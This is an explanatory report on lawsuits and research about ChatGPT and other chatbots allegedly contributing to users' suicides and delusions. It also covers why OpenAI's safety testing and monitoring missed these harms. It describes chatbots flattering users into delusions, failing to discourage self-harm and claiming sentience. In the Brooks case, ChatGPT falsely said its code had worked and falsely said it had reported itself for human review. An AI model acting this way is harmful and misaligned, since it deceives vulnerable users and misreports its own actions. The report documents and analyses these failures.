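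The company also argued that Adam had misused the product. Its terms prohibited users from asking for advice about self-harm and warned them not to rely on ChatGPT's output as their only source of truth. According to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, the company's answer to the lawsuit attributed the harm, at least in part, to his "unauthorised" and "improper" use.

The two sides disagree less about the facts than the headlines suggested. The complaint itself quotes Adam as saying that he had been suicidal since he was about 11, and it describes ChatGPT suggesting help and then carrying on. Whether the chatbot caused his death despite his earlier troubles is a separate question from how the danger came to light, and OpenAI's answer does little to help the company on the second question. ChatGPT made a hundred referrals in seven months, about one every two days, and each was a response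 suited to a person at risk. OpenAI's argument about its terms of use has a similar weakness. If asking about self-harm broke the rules, Adam broke them openly for months while the company could read every message, and neither side's account mentions OpenAI doing anything to enforce them.

OpenAI gave the court the full transcripts under seal, so outsiders could not check the competing counts against them. In *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025), OpenAI said it wanted to limit how much sensitive evidence it cited publicly. It added on 17 December that the Raines had chosen to keep only part of the transcripts sealed, and that it would follow the court's decision.

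### How one case brought out others

On 6 November 2025, ten weeks after the Raines sued, two legal organisations filed seven more suits against OpenAI in California. The suits concerned six adults and one teenager, four of whom had died by suicide, according to Fortune (2025). The teenager, Amaurie Lacey, 17, was among the dead and had turned to ChatGPT for help. The other three were Shamblin, 23, Enneking, 26, and Ceccanti, 48, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026). All seven suits allege that OpenAI released GPT-4o, the model Adam had also used, despite internal warnings that it was dangerously sycophantic.

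Four of the users had died, so their families had to bring the suits and reconstruct what had happened from the messages left behind. The other three users could describe their conversations themselves. Several of the suits that followed the Raines' concern delusions rather than suicide.

Kristie Carrier sued on 11 June 2026 over the death of her daughter Alice. Alice had confided in ChatGPT on the night she died, according to CBS News' *She confided in ChatGPT the night of her suicide*, so her mother could have learned of the conversation only when it was too late to intervene. By the time Carrier sued, lawyers had an established form for such cases, and her complaint, *Carrier v. OpenAI* (2026), makes the same seven legal claims as the Raines' original complaint, in the same order.

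Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Rabieh in Lebanon, died in April 2026. His father, Charbel, sued OpenAI in San Francisco on 14 October. Mathias had used ChatGPT since 2023 for schoolwork, photo captions and questions about religion, and his family never worried about it. The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026) reports the allegation that the conversations changed after he mentioned a book about the Stoic emperor Marcus Aurelius, with ChatGPT acting as a philosophical mentor and introducing dark ideas about existence without prompting. In late March Mathias asked it whether he should kill himself. The suit alleges that it neither ended the conversation nor alerted anyone, and romanticised the deaths of ancient figures such as Seneca. On 22 April it helped him schedule social media posts to appear after his death.

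A farewell video first made Mathias's father, Charbel Habib, suspect that something else lay behind the death. Lebanon's Internal Security Forces examined Mathias's devices, but the family heard nothing for three months. Habib eventually reached lawyers in the United States, including Meetali Jain, who had also worked on the Raine complaint. Her organisation, Tech Justice Law (2026), says that Mathias had no history of mental illness and that the police found no family or emotional cause for his death. This is the plaintiffs' summary of the investigation, and Mathias could have hidden his troubles from both his family and the police.

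His case is harder for classifiers to catch than Adam's. Charbel Habib counted 32 uses of "eudaimonia" (the Greek philosophers' word for a life well lived) and "flourishing" in three sessions, according to KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight*. Software that looks for talk of self-harm would not flag either word. If the family is right about how the conversations affected him, much of the damage occurred before there was anything obvious to flag. The question he asked in late March, nearly four weeks before he died, was obvious enough to flag.

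It also came seven months after the Raines had made the danger public. By then OpenAI had introduced parental controls that notify parents when their child may be in danger, and had announced a similar feature for adults, who would name a trusted contact. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) describes both. Such notifications pass warning signs on to another person, which did not happen in Adam's case. But only parents who use the controls receive them, and parents who think ChatGPT is harmless, as the Habibs and the Raines did, have little reason to set up the controls.

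The number of suits depends on who opens a phone, who recognises what they find there and who reaches a lawyer, so its rise does not measure how often ChatGPT harms people. A few organisations handled many of the known cases. Tech Justice Law helped file the first suits against Character.AI, then the Raines', and later the Habibs'. The Social Media Victims Law Center worked with it on the seven suits of November 2025 and on the Habib case. Other bereaved families could learn from each new suit what to search for, so cases could multiply even if the harm were becoming rarer. A family that never looked would not appear in any count. The Raines' lawyers wrote that ChatGPT's role would have stayed hidden forever if the parents had not searched their son's devices. OpenAI held the same messages, so that role would have been hidden from everyone except the company.

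### The coordinated cases in San Francisco

In early February 2026, Judge Stephen M. Murphy granted a petition to bring 12 of the cases together. Of the eight that the plaintiffs described in their motion, five concerned deaths, so MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026) is wrong to call all 12 wrongful death suits. The proceeding is called ChatGPT Product Liability Cases, or JCCP 5431, after California's procedure for Judicial Council Coordination Proceedings. Under this procedure, suits from different counties that raise common questions go before a single judge, who can settle shared legal disputes once and keep the parties from having to repeat the exchange of evidence, while each family keeps its own case.

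Lawyers told the court on 24 July that the suits, then about two dozen, could soon number 50 or more. Swift (2026), in *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward*, expected the litigation to last for years. By 1 December, 33 coordinated suits were before Judge Ethan Schulman.

The main legal dispute is whether a chatbot is a product or, as OpenAI argues, a service. Character Technologies has, for now, lost on this question in the Garcia case in Florida. The families suing OpenAI can cite Judge Conway's ruling in that case, but it does not bind a California court. They argue that features meant to create emotional intimacy are design choices, and that a dangerous design is a defect. KQED's report of 1 December treats whether the law can hold OpenAI responsible as an open question.

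The families' legal claims affect what the public may learn. Under strict liability, the families need to show that the product was defective, whether or not OpenAI was careless. Claims of negligence and failure to warn depend more on what the company knew or should have known. In April 2026 a federal judge, Richard Seeborg, refused to halt a related wrongful death suit in favour of the state cases. According to the Daily Journal, he reasoned partly that OpenAI might have known different things about the risk of users harming others and the risk of their harming themselves. Evidence of what it knew about either risk would help show whether the company detected the danger before the families did.

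OpenAI has asked people to wait for that evidence. In its February 2026 update, it argued that the first filings in such cases often leave out important circumstances. This is true of complaints in general, and OpenAI says it is true of the Raines'. A fuller record would supply what is missing. Because dozens of families are suing, a settlement with any one of them would be less likely to keep internal documents from coming out than Megan Garcia's settlement was.

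### The states' suits

Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026. Eight more states followed on 14 October: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. Their attorneys general coordinated, used the same outside lawyers and included long identical passages in their complaints, but each filed in their own state's courts. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) points out that nine state courts may now consider many of the same claims in parallel.

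The states chiefly accuse OpenAI of falsely assuring the public, and parents in particular, that ChatGPT was safe. They cite cases in which it allegedly encouraged suicide, violence or paranoia, or gave dangerous medical advice. They also accuse the company of collecting children's data without proper consent, and some of their claims concern AI agents that broke into computer systems. A deception claim depends on whether what a company told its customers matched what was true or what it knew. The states may therefore be able to win without proving that ChatGPT caused any particular death, the point OpenAI has contested hardest in its defense against the Raines.

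According to Bernard and Hendrix, the complaints rely on whistleblowers and other internal critics to argue that OpenAI should have known about the dangers. If that evidence holds up, people inside the company had already raised concerns before the families became the first to tell the public. The low-stakes discovery claim would then fail because the error was noticed but not corrected.

OpenAI responded that it had built protections for children into ChatGPT and would keep improving them. In August 2026 it had introduced a version for teenagers, with stronger safeguards around suicide and sexual conversation. According to Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026), a report by the Associated Press, everything alleged in the complaints may predate that release. The states answer that the current version is not clearly safer.

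## How was it found out that chatbots can reinforce delusions?

People who develop delusions while using a chatbot don't report them as a fault in the product, because they think the chatbot is right. The known cases tended to come out only after the belief had collapsed or put somebody in hospital, even though many of the people affected, unlike those who died by suicide, are alive and can describe what happened.

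### Delusion, psychosis and mania

The DSM, the standard American handbook of psychiatric diagnoses, defines delusions as fixed beliefs that do not change in light of conflicting evidence. Psychosis is a broader term. In the National Academy of Medicine's *What is AI Psychosis?*, the Columbia University psychiatrist Ragy Girgis lists four kinds of psychotic symptom: delusions, hallucinations, disorganised behaviour and disorganised speech. Mania is a mood disturbance with abnormally high energy, little sleep and racing thoughts. It is typical of bipolar disorder and can bring grandiose delusions.

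Girgis stresses that conviction comes in degrees. Most people hold a few odd ideas without being certain of them, and psychiatrists call an idea a full delusion only when the person is completely certain of it. He worries that a chatbot may move someone from 20 per cent conviction to 30, or from 99 to 100. Once conviction reaches 100 per cent, he considers the illness treatable but not curable. He thinks chatbots generally strengthen an idea that the user already had. Here, a "chatbot-reinforced delusion" means a false fixed belief that a chatbot helps to start, confirm or elaborate over a series of conversations.

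Newspapers usually call this "AI psychosis". *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination*, a medical article on chatbot safety, attributes the phrase to the media, and Girgis says it is not a clinical diagnosis. Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, prefer "AI delusions", because a delusion is a symptom and "psychosis" suggests a diagnosis. A commentary in Psychiatric Times (2025) said it was far too early to add chatbot-related disorders to the diagnostic manuals, because so few systematic studies existed. The press term also covers different problems. Girgis thinks the most common is probably one that newspapers rarely describe, in which a chatbot persuades someone with schizophrenia to stop taking medication.

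### How the loop works

The loop starts with an unusual idea, which the user may hold only half seriously. Stanford HAI, the university's AI institute, describes how the model affirms the idea and sometimes helps build an imaginary world around it. Training on human ratings helps explain why the model agrees. It elaborates because a language model produces text by predicting a fitting continuation of the whole conversation so far. Once a conversation reads like the story of a great discovery, the fitting continuation is another discovery. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, compares chatbots to improvising actors in DT Next's *Chatbots can go into a delusional spiral. Here's how it happens*, a reprint of a *New York Times* investigation. She says that advice to get some sleep and talk to a friend would be "pretty lame" at such a point in the story.

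A user can reason sensibly and still go wrong. Suppose, to use invented figures, that he gives his idea a 10 per cent chance of being sound and assumes that the chatbot is twice as likely to endorse a sound idea as an unsound one. The odds start at 1 to 9 and double with each endorsement, so after five they are 32 to 9, or about 78 per cent. But if the chatbot would have endorsed the idea either way, its answers are not evidence, and he should still put the chance at 10 per cent however many times he asks.

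ChatGPT used to start each new conversation without information from earlier ones. By April 2025 its memory was on by default, so a user's delusional belief could carry over from one chat to the next. Reports of delusional conversations seemed to rise at about the same time, according to DT Next. This is weak evidence that memory contributed, because OpenAI also released, and quickly withdrew, an unusually sycophantic update that April.

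Users also have less contact with people who might disagree with them. Psychiatrists have long known of *folie à deux*, in which one person comes to share another's delusion, and which often ends only when the two are separated. The University of Michigan Medical School's *AI and psychosis* warns that separation is harder when the other is a chatbot, and that a user who tells nobody about the conversations may get into deeper trouble than without AI.

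### From a warning to a support group

Søren Dinesen Østergaard, a psychiatrist at Aarhus University in Denmark, described the danger before anyone had verified a case. He had tried ChatGPT and had a "gut feeling" that it could be risky for people prone to delusions, according to Aarhus University's *Professor sees urgent need for research on AI chatbots*. In August 2023 he published an editorial in *Schizophrenia Bulletin*. According to PsyPost, a psychology news site, he argued that talking to something that seems alive while knowing it is a machine is unsettling and could trigger psychosis in predisposed people, especially if the chatbot confirmed far-fetched ideas. His made-up examples included a user who believes that a foreign intelligence agency is spying on him through the chatbot, and another who thinks he has devised a planet-saving climate plan with ChatGPT.

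The second example closely resembles the case of Pierre, the Belgian whose death had become public five months earlier, though newspapers had presented his case mainly as a suicide. Østergaard reached his hypothesis by using the product and thinking about his patients, without relying on cases of harm. But he could not change the product, and he advised clinicians to learn enough about chatbots to recognise the symptoms.

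In March 2025, a woman told the US Federal Trade Commission that her son had suffered a delusional breakdown, and that ChatGPT had told him to stop taking his medication and to stop listening to his parents. *Chatbots Lead Users Into Rabbit Holes* reports that hers was one of seven complaints to the agency about chatbots causing or amplifying delusions and paranoia. She complained before the April update, so that update cannot have been the only source of the problem.

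On 25 April police killed Alex Taylor, a 35-year-old with several psychiatric diagnoses who had come to believe that OpenAI had murdered a conscious being he had met in its software. His father had called the police that day, hoping they would take his son for a psychiatric evaluation. *An ex-OpenAI researcher's study of a million-word ChatGPT conversation* (Nolan, 2025) cites *Rolling Stone*'s reporting that ChatGPT at first appeared to encourage Taylor's delusions and anger, and only later urged him to seek help. *Rolling Stone* published the story in June, the same month that the *New York Times* ran a long article on other users. Delusional conversations have also preceded killings, including a murder-suicide in Old Greenwich, Connecticut, that the *Wall Street Journal* reported in August. Østergaard (2025) then returned to the subject in *Generative Artificial Intelligence Chatbots and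 Delusions: From Guesswork to Emerging Cases*.

Meanwhile, people affected had begun to look for one another. Etienne Brisson, a business coach in Quebec, had a relative who was hospitalised against his will for three weeks after becoming convinced that ChatGPT was sentient. Brisson found almost no help, so he searched Reddit for similar stories and invited people to fill in an online form. In the first week he wrote to about 25 people, and around ten replied, reporting six deaths or hospitalisations between them. Michigan Public's *AI chatbots upended their lives. Now they're finding support from each other* (2026) describes how his search led to the Human Line Project, a support group with about 200 members. Its moderators put willing members in touch with journalists and researchers.

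Brisson's first replies can't be used to estimate how common such breakdowns are, because he had written to people who were already describing one. But they show how much one person could find using a search box and a form. Girgis put the number of reported cases in the double digits, at a time when hundreds of millions of people were using AI. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.07 per cent of ChatGPT's weekly users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. The two figures measure different things, since a user can show signs of psychosis that ChatGPT did nothing to cause.

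### Allan Brooks

Allan Brooks, a 47-year-old corporate recruiter living outside Toronto, had no history of mental illness and had used ChatGPT for years for recipes and advice. On 6 May 2025, after watching a video about pi with his eight-year-old son, he asked ChatGPT to explain the number. He said that mathematics seemed to take a two-dimensional approach to a four-dimensional world, and ChatGPT called this "incredibly insightful". Within hours, he and ChatGPT were developing a theory in which numbers change over time.

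Over the next three weeks, Brooks spent about 300 hours in the conversation. He later gave the whole transcript to the *Times*, whose reporters counted 90,000 words from him and more than a million from ChatGPT. The chatbot named the theory "chronoarithmics" and claimed to have used it to break the encryption that protects banks and governments. It had first written real programs for the task, but when they made little headway, it falsely reported that they had worked. Brooks could not read the code. Terence Tao, a leading mathematician who examined some of the work for the *Times*, said that it mixed the precise meanings of mathematical terms with looser ones.

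Brooks asked more than 50 times whether any of this was real, and each time ChatGPT had a chance to end the episode. On the first night he asked if he sounded delusional, and it answered "not even remotely crazy". When he pointed out that he hadn't finished high school, it brought up Leonardo da Vinci. A week later he came close to the truth when he asked whether the chatbot was stuck in a role-playing loop that existed only within their conversation. Milton (2026), in *Man vs. Machine*, quotes its reply that he was "deep in the woods of something real". People with a fixed delusion don't usually keep checking it, so his doubts suggest that he was never completely convinced.

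On ChatGPT's advice, Brooks warned the US National Security Agency, the Canadian police and other bodies that their security had failed. Almost nobody answered, and ChatGPT treated the silence as evidence that the findings were serious. It told him that at least one national security agency was probably watching him, and he began checking the street for a black van. His older brother told him to snap out of it. When Brooks repeated this to ChatGPT, it explained at length why he did not have delusions of grandeur and offered to help him write a simpler version of the story for his brother. His friends were less able to help because the screenshots he sent had excited some of them too.

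He stopped believing the theory after consulting Gemini, the Google chatbot he used at work. When he first described the theory to it with enthusiasm, it replied that he would be a modern Einstein if the work held up. On 24 May he asked again in neutral, hypothetical terms, and Gemini said the chance that the discovery was real was close to zero. He then carried messages between Gemini and ChatGPT for half an hour, until ChatGPT admitted that the work was false.

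The *Times* tested whether Gemini was simply a better product. It gave short excerpts of the conversation to Gemini 2.5 Flash and to Claude Opus 4, from OpenAI's competitor Anthropic, and asked each to write the next reply. Both answered much as ChatGPT had, whichever part of the conversation they were given. This was a small experiment on one man's chat, but it suggests that Gemini had helped him because its replies weren't shaped by weeks of earlier conversation.

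Brooks demanded that ChatGPT report itself to OpenAI. It told him that it had, and that people were reviewing the conversation as a high-severity incident. None of this was true, because ChatGPT cannot trigger a human review, as Futurism explains. Brooks also reported the harm to OpenAI himself. After several automatic answers, a support agent, who may not have been human, replied that the case revealed "a critical failure in the safeguards".

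The complaint seems to have gone no further. Steven Adler, a safety researcher who had recently left OpenAI, studied the full transcript and published his analysis in October 2025. Nolan reports that Adler found the support team's responses mostly generic or irrelevant. They included advice on personalisation settings, and nobody passed the case to the team responsible for users' safety. The public learned of the case when the *Times* published its investigation on 8 August, nearly eleven weeks after Brooks's belief collapsed. The reporters had found him through a comment he posted on Reddit.

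Adler also ran classifiers on a stretch of more than 200 messages. According to Futurism, OpenAI had developed these tools with MIT and made them public earlier that year. They classified 86 per cent of ChatGPT's messages as showing unwavering agreement and 91 per cent as affirming that Brooks was unique. The figures would be more informative alongside scores for ordinary conversations, in which a chatbot presumably also agrees with the user most of the time. Still, unlike a self-harm classifier, these tools measure flattery directly.

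OpenAI told Nolan that the conversation involved an earlier version of ChatGPT, and that the company had since improved the chatbot's responses to people in distress. A Stanford psychiatrist who read hundreds of pages of the conversation saw signs that Brooks had a manic episode with psychotic features, and thought his cannabis use was significant. But his therapist did not consider him psychotic or clinically delusional.

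### What researchers found in chats and medical records

Moore, who had helped the *Times* interpret Brooks's transcript, led the largest study of such conversations. He and his colleagues collected logs containing 391,562 messages from the conversations of 19 users who reported psychological harm. Many of the logs came through the Human Line Project, and some came from people whose stories had already appeared in the press. The researchers drew up 28 categories of message, such as a user expressing a delusion or a chatbot claiming to be sentient. They used a language model to label every message, and in a sample of 560 labels, about 78 per cent matched their own.

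The study labelled 15.5 per cent of the users' messages as delusional, and 21.2 per cent of the chatbots' messages as misrepresenting the chatbot as sentient. It also offers some evidence of a feedback loop between user and chatbot. After a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times more likely to do the same within its next three messages. Conversations lasted more than twice as long after a romantic message as after other messages. When users expressed suicidal thoughts, which the researchers confirmed by hand in 69 messages, the chatbot discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help in only 56.4 per cent of cases. One of the 19 users died by suicide.

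These logs cannot be used to estimate how often chatbots reinforce delusions, because the researchers recruited people who already believed they had been harmed. The researchers also had no comparable logs from heavy users who came to no harm. It is unclear whether romantic messages prolong conversations or long conversations become romantic. The logs do not include medical diagnoses.

Danish researchers studied a different group of people by searching the notes of the psychiatric services in the Central Denmark Region for the words "chatbot" and "ChatGPT". They identified 38 patients for whom chatbot use might have done harm, most commonly by worsening or consolidating a delusion. In Aarhus University's *New research*, Østergaard attributes this to chatbots' "inherent tendency to validate the user's beliefs". These patients didn't have to join a support group or talk to a reporter to be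 counted, but they or their relatives had to mention the chatbot to a clinician who wrote it down, so the count probably misses many cases. It also leaves out people like Brooks who had no psychiatric care, and the notes don't show how ill the same patients would have been without a chatbot.

In a case report, *Chatbots, delusions, and treatment failure*, Palaniyappan and Krishnadas (2026) describe a 19-year-old whose psychosis had improved little after six weeks of medication. His parents told the clinic that he had become secretive and was spending most evenings alone with a chatbot. Another report, *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot*, treats the chatbot as one of several influences and not the main cause. It recommends that clinicians ask patients which chatbots they use, how often and for what.

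### Tests with invented users and replayed conversations

Researchers can also test models without waiting for patients, by posing as deluded users. American university researchers published one such test in April 2025, the month before Brooks asked about pi. In one of their short messages, the supposed user said he was dead and wondered why everyone was treating him normally. According to Milton, GPT-4o, which Brooks would soon use, responded properly to delusions only 45 per cent of the time.

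Later tests imitate how delusions develop. In *The Psychogenic Machine* (2025), an invented user moves over 12 messages from loneliness or curiosity to a fixed belief, then asks for help acting on it. The user states the delusion openly in half of the 16 scenarios and disguises it as a plausible request in the other half. Running the scenarios on eight models produced 1,536 replies, and McGill University notes that some models protected the user better than others. Researchers in New York and London found similar differences with their own invented user. 404 Media's *Researchers Simulated a Delusional User to Test Chatbot Safety* reports that Grok and Gemini encouraged the delusions, while Claude and a newer ChatGPT model tried to slow the user down.

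*How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions* (2026) describes a slower version, in which researchers sent one message a day for 30 days to each of fifteen models. On the last day, Claude Opus 4.1 ended the conversation instead of answering. The researchers wrote the invented user's messages in advance, which makes the models easy to compare but leaves out how a chatbot's replies might talk a user out of his belief or flatter him further into it. Most tests also use the connection meant for software developers, whereas the public uses an app that may add memory and other features. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) compares the two directly.

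To get closer to real use, Moore and a partly different team replayed real conversations in *DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026). They gave newer models 589 excerpts from the logs of 18 users, each ending with a user message, and had another model judge the next reply. GPT-4o showed delusional behaviour, such as endorsing a false belief or claiming to be sentient, in 50.3 per cent of its replies, compared with 15.6 per cent for the later GPT-5.4. When the researchers added 350 earlier messages, the rate at which models failed to discourage self-harm after a user expressed suicidal thoughts rose from 30.0 to 41.1 per cent.

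This is the best evidence that a short test can make a model look safer than it is in a long conversation. But the researchers chose excerpts because something had gone wrong in them, and they never fed a model's new reply back into the conversation. A replay that starts in the second week can't show whether a better model would have steered Brooks away from his theory on the first evening. The test also depends on transcripts that harmed users chose to share.

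### Survivors go to court

In June 2025, Brooks contacted Meetali Jain, the lawyer who later worked on the Raine and Habib cases. Milton writes that she didn't grasp at first how serious his situation was, because every chatbot suit she knew of involved a minor and Character.AI. She took his case as more reports of delusions appeared over the summer. He sued in November as one of the seven plaintiffs in that month's group of suits. He wants OpenAI to alert a user's emergency contacts to delusional beliefs and to accept an independent monitor. OpenAI called his experience heartbreaking and promised further improvements.

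A graver complaint, Tech Justice Law's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Foundation*, alleges that Lines, a 34-year-old Californian with bipolar disorder, told ChatGPT on 1 March 2025 that he believed he was Jesus Christ. When he wrote that he was afraid it was all "a crazy delusion", the chatbot allegedly described a possible divine calling and said that doubt was part of the journey. He attempted suicide later that month and survived. If the excerpts are fair, he was expressing doubt that a friend or doctor could have used to help him. *Lawsuit says ChatGPT encouraged disabled man's suicide attempt* (Carroll, 2026) reported the suit on 29 July 2026, sixteen months after the events.

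Mariah Hill and Garrett Works sued OpenAI in October 2026. Both say that months of manipulation by ChatGPT left them with psychosis, from which they are now recovering. Tech Justice Law, which represents them, says Hill longed to communicate with a loved one who had died and Works wanted a reliable source of information. It expects their suits to join the coordinated cases in San Francisco. Both plaintiffs can testify about what they believed and when they began to doubt it, which a transcript records only in part, though OpenAI's lawyers can question how well they remember a period of psychosis.

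## Why did testing and monitoring not catch the errors first?

Before releasing each new version of ChatGPT, OpenAI ran automatic tests of ability and behaviour, had in-house experts talk to the model, ran safety tests, and tried the model on a small number of users, according to its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). After release, the company also held users' conversations. It still missed harms that families later found by reading the chats on a single phone. The tests were mostly short and left out some of the harms. The faulty behaviour was also harder to detect because users tended to like it, it may have appeared only with certain people, and the gravest cases were rare. Most of the evidence concerns OpenAI, because Character Technologies' internal records remain closed.

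### Short tests and long conversations

The simplest safety test gives a model one message, such as a request for dangerous instructions, and scores the reply. It is cheap and easy to repeat. Long conversations are harder to test because the user's next message depends on the model's last reply, so two models given the same opening soon end up in different conversations.

In a passage that Hendrix quotes, the Raines' lawyers allege that OpenAI evaluated GPT-4o's safety "almost entirely through isolated, one-off prompts". They infer this from the system card for GPT-5, the document in which OpenAI reports its tests of that model. PPC Land reports that, according to the complaint, GPT-4o scored 100 per cent on single-prompt tests about self-harm but 73.5 per cent on dialogues of several turns. Length may not explain the whole drop, because OpenAI designed the newer test to be harder as well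 as longer. But once a model gets everything right on a test, that test can no longer show whether one version is safer than another.

The plaintiffs also say that OpenAI rushed its testing of GPT-4o. In the Lines suit, Tech Justice Law alleges that Altman brought the launch forward to 13 May 2024, a day before Google was due to present a competing model, and overruled staff who wanted more time. Testing allegedly took one week, compared with more than six months for GPT-4. Tech Justice Law's *Kristie Alice Carrier v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) makes the same allegation, and the Raines' complaint says the new deadline "made proper safety testing impossible", according to the Los Angeles Times (2025). The Lines complaint cites a *Financial Times* article in which one person said that testers had found some of GPT-4's dangerous capabilities only after two months. The complaint also repeats criticisms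 of hasty testing from the article, but these may partly concern models later than GPT-4o because the article appeared in April 2025.

If OpenAI rushed its testing, as alleged, that was a serious fault, but it probably wasn't the main reason the company missed these harms. Even six months of testing with single questions would not have shown how the model behaved in long conversations. OpenAI also released five major updates to GPT-4o in its first year, so the May 2024 tests covered a different version from the one Adam Raine was using when he died.

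On the day the Raines sued, OpenAI acknowledged in *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) that its safeguards worked more reliably in short exchanges and that parts of the model's safety training might "degrade" as a conversation grew. For example, ChatGPT might correctly suggest a helpline when a user first mentioned suicide, but much later give an answer that the safeguards should have prevented. A spokesperson repeated this to Gizmodo the next day, adding that the company had "learned over time" that it could happen. Neither statement says when OpenAI learned this. OpenAI had at least one early hint in 2023, when Microsoft put its technology into the Bing search engine and the chatbot made threats in extended conversations and told a newspaper columnist that it loved him. The *New York Times* investigation *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries,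 2025) reports that the episode prompted a discussion inside OpenAI about models that manipulate people.

Length would matter even if the safeguards never weakened. Suppose a model replies safely on 99 per cent of turns, a turn being one user message and the reply to it, and that each failure is independent of the others. The chance of getting through n turns without a failure is

0.99^n

A model that scores 99 per cent on single questions would fail at least once in about 10 per cent of ten-turn conversations and about 87 per cent of 200-turn conversations, assuming each turn carries the same independent 1 per cent risk of failure.

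Suppose a chatbot's safeguards weaken during a conversation, so that the chance of failure rises steadily from 0.5 per cent on the first turn to 1.5 per cent on the 200th. A test of opening messages would find a failure rate of 0.5 per cent. A developer who assumed that this rate stayed constant would expect 37 per cent of 200-turn conversations to be free of failures, but only about 13 per cent would be. This calculation treats failures as independent, whereas a model that has failed once is likely to fail again. Real failures would therefore affect fewer conversations than the calculation suggests, but the users in those conversations would encounter many of them.

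Moore and colleagues found direct evidence that earlier messages change a model's behaviour by replaying harmed users' chats to GPT-5.4. They estimated that each additional 100 messages of history raised the share of delusional replies by about four percentage points, and the share of replies expressing a personal bond with the user by about six. These effects remained after they allowed for how often the same behaviour had already occurred in the chat. They found no clear effect on sycophancy.

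Many tests that use conversations keep them short. *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* (2026) reports that they usually last three to ten turns. In its own, much longer tests, a safe first reply did not reliably predict safe behaviour later. The simulated users in those tests were trying to break the model's safeguards, which most people in distress don't do. But ordinary conversations can also go wrong, even within a few turns. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026) draws on real ChatGPT conversations of two to five turns in which the first reply met the researchers' requirements and a later one did not.

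Counting unsafe replies also misses a problem that *AI Psychosis* (2026) describes, in which individually harmless replies can together reinforce a delusion. To detect this, a person or program has to assess the whole conversation, and sometimes several conversations together. OpenAI first introduced tests that simulate extended conversations about mental health, emotional reliance and self-harm ahead of its GPT-5.3 Instant model, well after the first lawsuits.

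### Harms that the tests left out

OpenAI has said that the safety tests that could stop a release were mostly about malicious users, though it also tested how its models answered questions about suicide and health. But a man who comes to believe he has discovered a new kind of mathematics isn't malicious, and a chatbot can congratulate him without breaking any rule. OpenAI's standard measure, "not_unsafe", is the share of replies that contain nothing its policies disallow, so it can't detect harmful replies that those policies don't cover.

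OpenAI's staff had thought about emotional reliance for years. In 2020 the companion app Replika was using the company's language model, and many Replika users fell in love with their chatbots. Gretchen Krueger, a policy researcher at OpenAI, tested the model with questions about eating disorders and suicidal thoughts and found that it sometimes gave disturbingly detailed guidance. Some colleagues shared her worry about Replika, while others argued that adults should be free to do as they liked. OpenAI and Replika eventually parted ways. Krueger told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that some of the later harm to users "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen". Her tests, five years before the lawsuits, had led to the kind of discovery that OpenAI's theory predicts.

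OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024), published on 8 August, nearly three months after the model's launch, has a section on emotional reliance. Some early testers had used language suggesting they were forming a bond with the model. One told it, "This is our last day together", according to *OpenAI safety researchers warn of GPT-4o’s emotional impact*. OpenAI's researchers considered these cases apparently benign but wanted to know the effects over longer periods. They also recognised that a chatbot that remembers personal details could encourage dependence, and promised further study.

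That autumn, as promised, OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology surveyed more than 4,000 ChatGPT users and ran a month-long study of 981 people who agreed to use it daily. GPT-4o's humanlike voice, which the researchers had suspected of causing harm, made no difference. The people who used ChatGPT most had the worst mental and social outcomes. This does not prove that heavy use harmed them, because lonely people may turn to a chatbot more often, but it did identify heavy users as a group worth watching.

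Research of this kind did not yet affect which models OpenAI released. On 27 October 2025, nearly fifteen months after the system card, the company announced in *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* that it would add emotional reliance and mental health emergencies other than suicide to its baseline safety tests. In the meantime, Adam Raine had died and Allan Brooks had spent three weeks on his theory.

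OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) confirms that the company had no tests for emotional reliance, or for replies to users with signs of delusion, psychosis or mania, when it released its August 2025 model. When OpenAI later ran such tests on that model, it scored 0.507 for emotional reliance and 0.273 for the replies, where 1 is perfect. It did far better on two self-harm tests that OpenAI was already using, scoring 0.874 and 0.805. OpenAI builds all these tests from difficult cases, so the scores don't show how often the model fails in ordinary use.

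Monitoring after release had a similar gap. OpenAI's investigators looked for fraud, foreign influence campaigns and, as the law requires, child exploitation material. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found that they were not yet searching conversations for signs of self-harm or distress. The Raines' lawyers describe hundreds of flags, which is consistent with this finding if nobody looked at them.

### The update that users liked

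In March 2025, Altman and other OpenAI leaders received strange emails from people who said that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had and was explaining the mysteries of the universe to them. Although the senders were delighted with ChatGPT, their emails were an early warning. Altman asked some of his staff to look into it, and Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, later said the emails had put the new behaviour "on our radar".

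Meanwhile, OpenAI was preparing its next update to GPT-4o. The company trains its models on several reward signals, which score a reply for correctness, helpfulness, safety and how much users like it. The weights on these signals determine what the model learns to favour. For this update, the engineers added a signal from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT and changed how the model used memory and recent information. Each change had looked beneficial by itself.

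The engineers made many candidate versions and chose the handful with the best scores for intelligence and safety. They tested these on some users in an A/B test, which gives different versions to randomly chosen groups and compares the results. Four employees said that users preferred the replies of one version, known internally as HH, and were more likely to return to it daily.

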